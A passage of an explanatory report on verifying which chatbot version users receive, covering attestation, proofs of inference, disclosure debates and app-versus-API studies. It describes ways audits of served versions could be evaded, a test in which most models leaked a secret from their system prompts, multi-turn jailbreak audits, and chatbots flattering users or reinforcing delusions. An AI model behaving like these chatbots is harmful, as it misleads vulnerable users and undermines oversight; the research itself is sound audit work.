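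To get around such limits, their protocol lets an enclave certify that a compressed copy came from a particular full model, so the auditor can test the copy while users receive the original. This considerably weakens the link between the tested model and the served one. On MMLU, a widely used exam, the compressed copy scored 51.4% and the fuller version 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. If compression can change exam scores, it can also change refusals, so the score in the log may not describe the model that users get.

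Two large consumer services already use attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect them. Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, works similarly for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. The app checks the server's measurement against a ledger kept by a third party.

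Both companies built these systems to assure users that the operator cannot read their messages. Neither system links a version to a safety evaluation. Adding an auditor's report to each log entry would create that link, and the phones already check the log.

### One line in a system prompt

Suppose an auditor tests version *H* of a chatbot in March and finds that it accurately answers questions about past elections. The provider enters *H* in the log with the auditor's report. In April, someone adds a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to decline questions about who won an election.

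The prompt's hash changes, which changes the combined hash to *H*′. When the servers restart, their chips measure the new software and sign *H*′. A user's app receives a valid signature, finds no entry for *H*′ and does not send the question. To get the app working again, the provider must have *H*′ evaluated, log it openly as untested, or restore the old prompt.

The same edit can go undetected if the prompt is outside the measured software. Suppose version *H* downloads the current prompt and flags from a settings server whenever a chat begins. The auditor tests *H* with March's prompt. In April the provider edits the prompt on the settings server, which no chip measures. The chatbot's own software is unchanged, so the chips sign *H* again, the app finds *H* in the log, and the check passes even though the chatbot now refuses the question.

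To prevent this, the measured software has to hash everything it downloads and reject anything not in the log. Schnabl and colleagues' serving enclave does this for model weights, and an engineer could extend the rule to prompts and flags. A filter that runs on a separate server needs its own attestation. An auditor who certifies *H* should therefore check the source code for every connection to another machine, since a product built around remotely controlled flags will have many.

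### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For a chatbot, the statement is that the weights in a published commitment produce a particular reply to a particular prompt.

The provider answers the question and records the intermediate calculations. It expresses the rules of the calculation as equations, commits to the record, and then must show that the equations hold at random points. A hash of its commitments determines the points, so the provider cannot choose convenient ones. A false record would almost certainly fail. The user checks a short proof and needs neither the weights nor a GPU. *NanoZK* (2026) divides this work by layer, with a hash linking each layer's output to the next layer's input. As part of the check, the user compares the weight commitment with the model that the provider announced.

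Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. Its overhead is 70 to 95 times ordinary inference, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, took 17.7 hours to check a proof for the same model, though on different hardware and with a different task.

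Two more systems appeared the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves replies from models with public weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to cover a commercial service's hidden prompts as well.

| System | Largest model with published full proofs | Proving | Checking | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times ordinary inference | About 17 seconds | Yes |
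| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times; 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds on one processor core | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds of GPU time for one reply | 11 seconds | Designed to; the security proof is incomplete |

FlashProve and Sable prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely continuation of a passage. Solberg points out that it does not check the random choice of words. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and whether the server cut it short, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Each Sable proof also reveals a little of the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all.

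The systems also differ in how they handle hidden prompts. A user needs the full text that the model received to check a Sable proof, and rejects the proof if the server has added a secret system prompt. Sable therefore suits a provider that publishes its prompts. In FlashProve-Next, the provider's commitment covers the hidden prompts, the weights, the number formats and the sampling rule, so changing one line of the prompt would change the commitment without revealing the text. The commitment does not cover outside classifiers or whether what a search tool returns is true. Many of the settings described so far, including Fable's topic filters, could therefore change without affecting the proof.

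FlashProve-Next saves work by checking random pieces of the calculation. If a provider fakes a share *s* of the work, it passes *k* random checks with probability

(1 − *s*)^*k*.

A provider that fakes half the work has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing 105 checks. Song allows for a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, and its chance of passing even once is still less than one in a trillion. The work is split into three pools with 105 checks each, for a default of 315. The weakness is the 50% threshold, because a provider that fakes slightly less than half the work is not guaranteed to be caught. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving.

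Another drawback of exact proofs is that Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its versions of two newer models score up to 1.7 points lower than the originals on standard exams. A safety evaluation of the original would not strictly apply to the whole-number version, so the auditor would have to test that version.

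The expense looks more manageable if the provider proves only some of its replies. Suppose it commits to the record of every reply, and the auditor then picks 1% of them at random. With FlashProve's overhead, proving those would add roughly 70 to 95% to the computing bill. As with test accounts, if the provider swapped the version in 1% of all replies, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one swapped reply.

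Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for much greater speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all its intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. It then reveals the values along one path through the network, and the user checks them in 12 milliseconds. The proof includes the weights along that path, which a company that keeps its model secret may not want to reveal.

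### How regulators check slot machines

Gambling regulators have compared installed software with approved software for decades. A slot machine's maker submits the game to a regulator or a testing laboratory, which records a hash of the approved program. An inspector can later open a machine on the casino floor, hash the installed program with an independent tool, and compare the two hashes.

Many slot machine games have several approved payback percentages, and the casino chooses among them, much as an AI provider sets a flag. Inspectors therefore check the setting as well as the program. The law also sets a minimum payback, 75% in Nevada and 83% in New Jersey. When casinos began changing games from a central server, Nevada required a machine to stand idle for several minutes before and after a change, so that the odds could not change while somebody was playing. A similar rule for chatbots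 might forbid changing the configuration during a conversation.

The checks depend on the honesty of the people who make them. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, an engineer at Nevada's gaming regulator whose job included examining machines, used his access to rig some of them. That is a reason for an AI regulator to let several organisations verify a hash independently. Its inspectors would also have to account for the fact that a chatbot user's next question may go to any of thousands of servers, whereas a casino player uses the same machine that the inspector opened.

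### Good versions, other servers and trusted chips

A valid attestation proves which version ran, but that version may be bad. If the provider in the earlier example logged *H*′ as untested and the app accepted it, every check would pass and the chatbot would still refuse to discuss the election. Supporters reply that judging the version is the evaluator's job. Attestation ensures that the evaluator's judgement applies to what users get, and users can at least treat a log entry with no report as a warning.

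A provider could also attest a few servers for auditors and send everyone else to different ones. The best defence is for users' own devices to check each server and refuse any that fails, as iPhones do with Private Cloud Compute. Apple also passes requests through another company's relay, which makes it hard to steer a particular person to a particular server. But the check on the phone relies on software that Apple writes. Chatbot providers usually write their own apps too, and a website can send different code on every visit. Independent researchers would therefore need to be able to inspect the app, or users would need a checker from someone else. Business customers are better placed to run the check themselves, because they write the software that calls the API.

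Even a perfect check on the device still lets the provider choose among permitted versions. If the log lists fifty versions, the provider can give one group of users the worst one, and each user will see a valid entry. Only the exposure logs would show who received which version. Hiding users' identities from the provider would prevent some of this targeting, but it would also interfere with legitimate differences, such as stricter filters for teenagers, unless the device reported the user's age group.

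Frequent changes would make the log longer, but it would still need little storage. Hashes of all 409,600 configurations of the modest product described earlier would fit in about 13 megabytes. Logging each value of each setting separately would take only 49 entries: 20 for the on/off flags, 5 for the personas, 4 for the tiers and 20 for the regions. The main constraint is evaluation, because settings that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and a company running hundreds of experiments cannot get a new audit for each. A workable log would have to include untested versions, clearly labelled, perhaps with a limit on how many users could receive one.

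Attestation also requires users to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Researchers have broken enclaves by watching for patterns in their activity or tampering with their memory. Schnabl and colleagues note that a chip's measurement covers its firmware, so users can refuse chips with a known flaw. Song says that attestation based on secure GPUs does not extend to Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs. Anthropic serves Claude on both, as well as on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to a company video that Willison transcribed. Unless Trainium and TPUs gained an equivalent, a user who insisted on attestation could use only some of Anthropic's hardware.

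Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each audit on several makers' chips, so that users can rely on whichever maker they trust. To fool a user who compared all the results, an attacker would have to compromise every maker's hardware. But the extra chips make secrecy harder to protect, since one compromised chip would be enough to leak the weights and the test questions.

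## The case for limited disclosure and testing by risk

A public log of every configuration a provider serves would mostly list versions that nobody had evaluated. Many providers, among others, doubt that such a log is worth keeping. They would rather make a few promises that hold for every version, test the versions that could do the most harm, and keep most other settings private.

Companies argued much of this case in 2025, while the EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of AI providers complained about the scale and frequency of the reporting the code would require. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to a ministry that February, and Microsoft's sent one paper of its own in February and another in April, according to two entries in Germany's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, 2025). None of the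 three papers discusses feature flags, because the drafts dealt mainly with models, but a duty to declare every flag would attract the same objections.

### Trivial switches and urgent repairs

Most switches in a consumer app probably have nothing to do with safety. They might move a menu or change the colour of a button. If eight of the ten flags in the modest product described earlier were cosmetic, an auditor would have reason to distinguish only 1,600 configurations instead of 409,600.

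Providers add that unnecessary work takes staff away from useful work. The joint paper proposed repeating evaluations after material changes instead of every six months. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft asked the drafters to drop a requirement to evaluate models for all relevant "existing and future system-level deployment scenarios". Its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, called for "risk-prioritized compliance".

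This is a strong argument against evaluating every combination of settings, but not against listing the settings, since the provider's software already holds the list. The provider may also misjudge which settings are trivial. xAI, for example, blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a harmless-looking instruction about tone. An auditor with the full list could at least question the provider's choices.

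Providers also need to make some changes quickly. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to curb its flattery, and a rule requiring prior approval would have delayed that fix.

The final code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does require a company to finish a full risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change to a model if the change means that the model's safety report needs updating. But few repairs would require an update, and companies could log the others the next morning without delaying them. The need for speed therefore doesn't justify keeping changes secret afterwards, even though it justifies making them without permission.

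### What disclosure gives attackers

Someone who knows exactly what a filter looks for can reword a request to get past it. Google made a similar point about a different EU code, which covers the marking of AI-generated content. It said free public detectors with detailed results would expose "attack surfaces", and that any detector should report only whether it had found a mark. The same reasoning applies to safety filters, because an attacker who sees a score can adjust a request until the score drops, but learns much less from a refusal alone. SIIA, a trade association for nearly 400 companies, also warned that overly rigid transparency rules might expose security vulnerabilities.

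Secrecy protects system prompts less well. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) describe a test called Nevan. They planted a secret code in the system prompts of models from an online catalogue and told the models to protect it. Of 363 models, 296 disclosed the code and 50 did not. The researchers discarded the other 17, which they could not reach with text prompts.

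The count has several limits. The code was a meaningless string of 16 characters, so the result may not hold for sensitive information. Most attempts were a single message, and all came from one AI agent steered by a researcher. The catalogue dates from 6 October 2026. The test did not evaluate defences such as output filters, which a finished product may have. The 50 models that did not reveal the code included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, but a model that resisted this attacker may not resist others.

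A determined attacker can often obtain a prompt that a law-abiding auditor never sees, so keeping prompts secret may hinder auditors more than attackers. But a filter that runs as a separate classifier is not in the text that a chatbot can be tricked into reciting. A provider can name the topics its filters cover, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, without publishing the score at which each filter triggers or the examples used to train it.

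### Experiments on users who do not know their group

People who run A/B tests also worry that disclosure could make the results less reliable, a concern missing from the three company papers. If a provider tells half its users that they have a more caring chatbot and then asks for ratings, the announcement alone could raise the scores. Some users might open a second account to get the other version.

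Medical researchers face the same difficulty and still disclose their trials. They register a trial publicly before it starts, and patients agree to take part knowing they may get the drug or a placebo, but not which. An AI provider could likewise announce that it was comparing two self-harm filters on up to 5% of adult accounts, without telling anyone which filter they had. If even knowing what was being tested would influence users, the provider could tell a regulator at the start and the public at the end.

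The comparison with medicine also counts against providers. A trial that exposed patients to extra risk would normally need an ethics committee's approval and the patients' consent. A provider that gives some users a weaker safety filter exposes them to a risk they don't know about. Providers may need to hide who is in which group to keep the results valid, but that is not a good reason to hide the experiment itself.

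### Trade secrets and disclosure to regulators

The providers' joint paper says that test processes and results are likely to include trade secrets. It proposes "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model" instead of a description of every test. Such a statement could omit which system prompt and filters were in use during the test, the information an auditor of hidden settings most needs.

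US lawyers are already arguing over whether a system prompt is a trade secret. OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, argues that its success depends on its system prompts, that users cannot see them without an attack, and that its terms of service forbid such attacks (Rutledge, 2025). But Rutledge points out that US law allows people to discover a trade secret by reverse engineering, and that courts have held that breaking terms of service does not make this improper. Users can also infer part of a prompt from the answers, such as the format it specifies.

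Some companies have more to lose than others from publishing their prompts. Anthropic publishes core prompts for its Claude apps and remains a leading developer. Its main asset is the model. A small company that rents someone else's model may have little of its own except the prompt, which a competitor could quickly copy.

According to a commentary by the legal research group LawAI, companies can more easily claim trade secrecy for specific details, such as a recipe, than for general information. By that reasoning, the method used to train a filter could well be a trade secret, but the fact that the filter is on for every teenager would be hard to defend as one. The EU's AI Act protects genuine trade secrets, but companies can obstruct its transparency rules by claiming that basic functions are proprietary (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

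A middle course is to disclose only to regulators. Margoni and King (2026) propose "authority-mediated trade secrecy", which makes trade secrecy a conditional right that an authority can review. The EU code already works roughly this way. Companies must send the AI Office their safety reports without redactions, except those that national security law requires. They send updates within five business days of approving them, or up to 15 business days later in some cases if they provide an interim report. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

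The full report must also describe the versions in use, including how their safeguards differ. The code doesn't specify which system prompt the report must include. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the report must include the prompts for all of the company's own products that use the model. That seems the better reading, because one prompt would reveal little about a model that runs in an app, on a social network and through an API. Chan also suggests that the AI Office compare the submitted prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted.

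Much of the industry accepted this arrangement. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the code's protection of trade secrets. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that by the end of July 2025 Microsoft had signed the code, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google had committed to it.

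Under confidential disclosure, journalists and academics would still have to search for versions that the regulator already knows about. The approach also depends on the regulator being independent of the provider, which would be doubtful for a government chatbot like America.gov.

### Promises that hold in every version

Supporters of limited disclosure want providers to declare *limits*, which are statements that hold in every configuration, instead of publishing a full list of settings. For example, "This filter is on for everyone" is a limit, but "This filter is on for 90% of accounts" is not, because it describes how a setting varies.

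Suppose a provider declares that a self-harm filter checks every answer its chatbot sends. To make the claim easy to test, it publishes a harmless phrase that the filter must always replace with a notice. A tester asks the chatbot to repeat the phrase, using any account, persona or region. If the phrase appears on the screen even once, the declaration is false. The provider can't dismiss the result as coming from an unusual version, because the declaration covers every version.

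The tester doesn't need a list of settings to do this, but a flag missing from the provider's own list can still make the promise false. Say the product has ten listed flags, and the provider finds that the filter works in all 1,024 combinations. An engineer then adds an eleventh flag that skips the filter to make answers faster, and forgets to list it. There are now 2,048 combinations, and the filter is off in half of them. If the provider repeats its test with the new flag off, the filter will again work in all 1,024 combinations tested, and the provider could renew its declaration in good faith even though it is false.

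Outside testers might not notice either. If the new flag reached 0.5% of accounts, testers with 100 independent accounts would have a 61% chance of missing it.

To make this mistake much less likely, a provider could have the server check for the filter's signed approval as the last step before sending an answer. If a flag skipped the filter, the answer would not be sent. An inspector could then read the code for that one step to confirm that no flag can bypass it, and attestation could show that the servers are running that code. The provider would disclose far less than if it released the full set of flags. However, the providers' joint paper proposed limiting outside evaluators to API access, which would rule out this inspection. A company that asks the public to accept a few promises instead of a list of its flags should at least let someone check how it keeps those promises.

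Limits also need careful wording. A provider could make the filter much less sensitive and still truthfully call it "always on", and the filter could still catch the published phrase while missing real cases. A better limit would require a minimum performance, such as blocking 95% of a set of test requests that the regulator keeps private and changes periodically. Even then, a limit covers only what the provider chose to promise, so nobody would learn from a guarantee about self-harm that a chatbot had stopped discussing elections.

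### Choosing what to test and what to report

Limits would cover the most serious dangers, and auditors would spend their remaining time on the riskiest and most widely served versions. The EU code takes a similar approach. In its provisions on assessing risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

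The choice of which versions to test should depend on both how risky each one is and how many people use it. Suppose 99.5% of users have a version that gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations about self-harm, and the other 0.5% have a version that does so in one of every 100. In a million such conversations across all users, the common version would give about 100 dangerous answers and the rare one would give about 50. An auditor who tested only the common version would miss a third of the dangerous answers.

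It is hard to know which version is riskiest before anyone has tested it. A missing filter is an obvious warning, but a small change to a prompt may not be. The provider also has the information needed to choose which versions to test, and a reason to choose ones that will do well. Auditors could reduce both problems by picking some versions at random from the complete list, but someone outside the company would need to see that list.

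The last part of the proposal is to report only changes that cross a threshold. In a February paper, Microsoft suggested updating safety reports after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". This would spare regulators thousands of entries about menus and buttons, but small changes can add up. If the threshold were a fall of two percentage points in how often a chatbot refused dangerous requests, ten successive one-point drops could lower the rate by ten points unreported. The provider should therefore compare each new version with the last fully evaluated version, rather than the one it replaced. In this example, it would have to report the second change.

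## How much behaviour differs between versions of the same product

How much the versions of a chatbot differ determines whether one careful audit can cover them all, and how much it matters which settings a provider keeps private. The best evidence comes from comparing the consumer app with the API, because outsiders can choose which of the two to use but can't choose their group in an A/B test.

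### Exam questions and medical advice

On exam questions, the gap between a product's API and its app is usually small. All seven systems that Wang and colleagues tested scored higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the average scores were 99.0% through the API and 98.6% in the app, but the gaps on other benchmarks were much wider.

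| System | API's average lead (points) | Benchmark with the widest gap | API score | App score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.0% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | AITA (resisting flattery) | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | AITA | 77.0% | 66.2% |
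| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | AITA | 79.2% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast | 4.3 | AITA | 85.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 1.9 | AITA | 86.6% | 78.8% |

Of the 63 comparisons, 42 showed a difference too large to put down to chance. The API did better in 40 of those and the app in two, both with GPT-5.3 Instant.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API. Moving GPT-5.4 from the API to the app lowered its scores by about as much. A company that chose a model by its API scores could therefore pick the wrong one for staff who use the app. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

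The apps were also less consistent than the API. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the app. For GPT-5.4 on WinoGrande, agreement in the app fell to 77.5%. A router sending some questions to a weaker model could explain this, but the data don't prove it.

System prompts may explain some of this variation between runs. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated prompts to their API requests, agreement between runs fell to 95.4%, close to the apps' level. Across the five systems with public prompts, the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could have a larger effect.

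Some of the gap may come from different models, because Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same snapshot. Only two of the six API names they used included a date. They also tested only one plan for each provider, so the difference could be larger or smaller for free users.

In medicine, the substance of an answer seems to vary less than its presentation. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API, three times each. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers averaged 377 words against the API's 268, and they were easier to read. ChatGPT also invited the user to continue in 98% of its answers, compared with 71% for the API, usually by asking for more information.

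The medical ideas in the answers, such as diagnoses and tests, changed much less. Their overlap between ChatGPT and the API was 0.615, where 1 means the same ideas every time. Repeated answers from a single surface overlapped only slightly more, at 0.653. The levels of care mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency visit, followed the same pattern. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison did not assess whether the advice was right.

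Several of the differences between ChatGPT and the API reversed from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT's answers were harder to read than the API's, and 67% of them invited the user to continue, compared with 99% for the API. Using a correction based on GPT-5.3 to estimate ChatGPT's behaviour from API results would have made the GPT-5.4 estimate worse.

Pu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT's Health mode, which OpenAI says uses models with health-specific training. They selected it for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were all about somebody else's health. A parent asking about a child's symptoms may therefore get a different configuration from an adult asking about their own, and neither would necessarily think of this as a setting.

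Other questions have produced wider differences in content. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) measured how close answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Repeated API answers scored 0.80 and repeated chat answers 0.86, but an API answer compared with a chat answer scored 0.63. Part of the difference was that sometimes only one of the two answers included an explanation.

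### Flattery and delusions

Versions differ more when the question is personal. The AITA benchmark is named after "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on who was in the wrong. The benchmark gives the model each dispute twice, told once by each side. If the model clears the narrator both times, it has contradicted itself to please the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in about 27% of disputes through the API and 56% in the app.

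*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports a larger version of this test, with 1,000 disputes and 57,000 responses in all. The researchers also checked open-ended advice for three milder habits: validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's account of the situation. Combining all four measures, they found sycophancy in 82% of ChatGPT's results in the app and 64% through the API. The figures were 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini.

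DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, with 61% in the app and 68% through the API. On the two-sided disputes, its API cleared both parties 82% of the time and its app 43%, the largest difference in the study.

The differences are probably not due to chance, because Klem and Peters asked every question three times in each app, analysed the three sets separately, and reached the same conclusion in 15 of 16 comparisons. Some of the apps' higher scores may not be faults, since a chatbot that validates somebody's feelings or criticises gently may just be polite. Contradictory verdicts on the same dispute are harder to excuse. Klem and Peters suspect that companies tell their apps to be warm and supportive, but their study cannot show which component caused the differences.

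A flattering answer can do more harm in a long conversation than in a short one. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in ChatGPT and half through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania. Two research assistants marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

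| Average score per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Helpful behaviour | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, where it referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. The gap was widest early in the conversation, and after about the fifteenth turn the two versions were similarly bad. A short test would therefore have made the app look safer than it was in long conversations.

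For GPT-5 the pattern reversed: harmful behaviour was slightly higher in the app, and helpful behaviour was lower. But each version was tested in only 14 conversations. The difference in harmful behaviour, 0.3, is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either score and could easily be chance, so the GPT-5 results are better read as showing no clear difference. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the figures are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves today.

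OpenAI's documentation said that the API name Kirgis and colleagues used for GPT-5 pointed to the snapshot "currently used in ChatGPT". Even if the model was the same, ChatGPT could differ from the API in other ways. For example, OpenAI had begun moving sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to a reasoning model, and gave no sign that it did the same in the API.

### Harmful requests and the problem of cause

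Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested whether chatbots would help with harms covered by a Canadian bill, including terrorism, child self-harm and deepfake intimate images. An attacking model began each conversation with an innocent question and worked towards the harmful request over up to 20 turns. A second model judged the replies. An attack succeeded if the product gave a convincing and specific answer. Each product faced 60 attacks on each surface, for a total of 420.

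| Product | Model through the API | Model in the app | Attacks that succeeded, API | Attacks that succeeded, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | Not separately identified | – | 5% |

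It would be natural to credit ChatGPT's safeguards with the fall from 62% to 38%. But the free app mostly ran a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes it began on GPT-5.5 and switched partway through the conversation. Two things changed at once. If *m* is the effect of changing the model and *s* is the effect of the app's prompts and filters, then, in percentage points,

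*m* + *s* = −24.

Many combinations of model and safeguard effects could produce the same 24-point difference. The smaller model might have been 24 points harder to trick, in which case the app's safeguards added nothing. Or it might have been 10 points easier to trick, and the safeguards cut the attacks' success rate by 34 points. Running the same attacks on GPT-5.3-mini without the app's safeguards would separate the two effects, if OpenAI offered that model through its API.

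Steel and colleagues' comparison of apps and APIs involves other unknowns. They reached the APIs through OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests to other companies' models and may not always use the developer's own servers. The apps also had memory, which the researchers could not always switch off. They searched the transcripts for references to earlier conversations and found none, but memory could have influenced an answer without being mentioned.

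The comparison is cleanest for Claude, because both surfaces ran Haiku 4.5. Its rates of 2% and 7% represent one and four successful attacks out of 60, a difference too small to mean much. All four successes in the app involved help with deepfake intimate images. ChatGPT failed all six of its deepfake tests on both surfaces, so whatever made its app safer overall did not protect against these requests.

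Meta AI's rate is low because a filter stopped 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening question. The filter blocks attackers, but it presumably also blocks some teenagers asking how to cope with exam stress.

Steel and colleagues ran each attack goal three times under the same conditions. For 27% of goals, at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed. Part of this variation comes from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence that a product is safe. Repeating tests is affordable, since the whole audit cost about $42 in API fees, not counting the researchers' own computing.

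### Gaps that change from month to month

Measuring the gap between two surfaces once and applying it later as a correction looks unwise, because a model's behaviour can change under the same API name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with an existing benchmark's mid-August results for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, while GPT-4o's results had hardly changed. OpenAI's update of 3 October, meant to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, may account for GPT-5's reversal.

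The app can also change while the API stays the same. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about "ethnic genetic interests", which mainstream biologists reject. In late October 2025, the web version of Grok 4 gave it scores from 10 to 92 out of 100, averaging 33. Two weeks later, its scores were between 70 and 75. The API averaged about 25 both times. Between the two tests, Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official record of the change.

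Averages can also hide changes. Google released a new Gemini Flash model during the Canadian audit, and Steel and colleagues repeated their API tests on it. The overall success rate for attacks rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%. But attacks seeking self-harm content fell from 10 successes in 12 attempts on the old model to 4 in 12 on the new one, while requests for help with bullying a child rose from one success in six attempts to six. These samples are small, but a regulator who saw only the totals would have missed both changes.

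The same release opened a gap between English and French. Attacks on the old model succeeded about equally often in English (57%) and French (60%), but attacks on the new one succeeded 77% of the time in English and 47% in French. Most of the other products gave similar results in the two languages.

### Personas, memory and regions

There is much less evidence about the other settings a provider can vary. None of these studies compared different personas of the same product, so they don't show how much changing a chatbot's persona affects its safety.

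There are indirect reasons to expect an effect. xAI blamed a line about tone for Grok's antisemitic posts, and a persona can consist of many such lines. Klem and Peters also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A persona's effect may be weaker, because it usually changes a model's instructions rather than its training.

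In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT users would be able to choose a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. In tests of the app by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o had scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. The new personality could bring back only GPT-4o's friendly manner, or also its tendency to reinforce delusions. Auditors can find out only by running the same conversations with the personality on and off.

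Researchers have done some testing of modes that change how long a model works. In February 2026, Scarso and colleagues tested their pseudo-scientific claim on three modes of Grok's web version. The default fast mode scored an average of 5.5, the thinking mode 19 and the expert mode 34. Any user could select any of the three from a menu.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on personalisation by Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), which found that ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a question differently in real users' sessions than when called without any history. This shows that personal context affects answers, but not how often it makes them more dangerous.

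*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots come to resemble their users. Fifteen Russian speakers filled in 11 psychological questionnaires, then had their usual chatbots do the same. Across 40 scales, the correlation between each person's scores and their chatbot's was between 0.44 and 0.88.

This is weak evidence of personalisation. Most people score low on some of these scales, such as severe depression, and higher on others, such as secure attachment, so the answers of a chatbot with no memory that described an average, healthy person would also correlate with most participants' scores. A stronger test would check whether each chatbot resembled its own user more than it resembled the other fourteen users, and more than a fresh account resembled that user.

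The possible harm is serious enough to justify better studies. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religious identity and did not recommend urgent care while the user had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). They cite no court finding that this happened, and a tester with an empty account could not have reproduced it.

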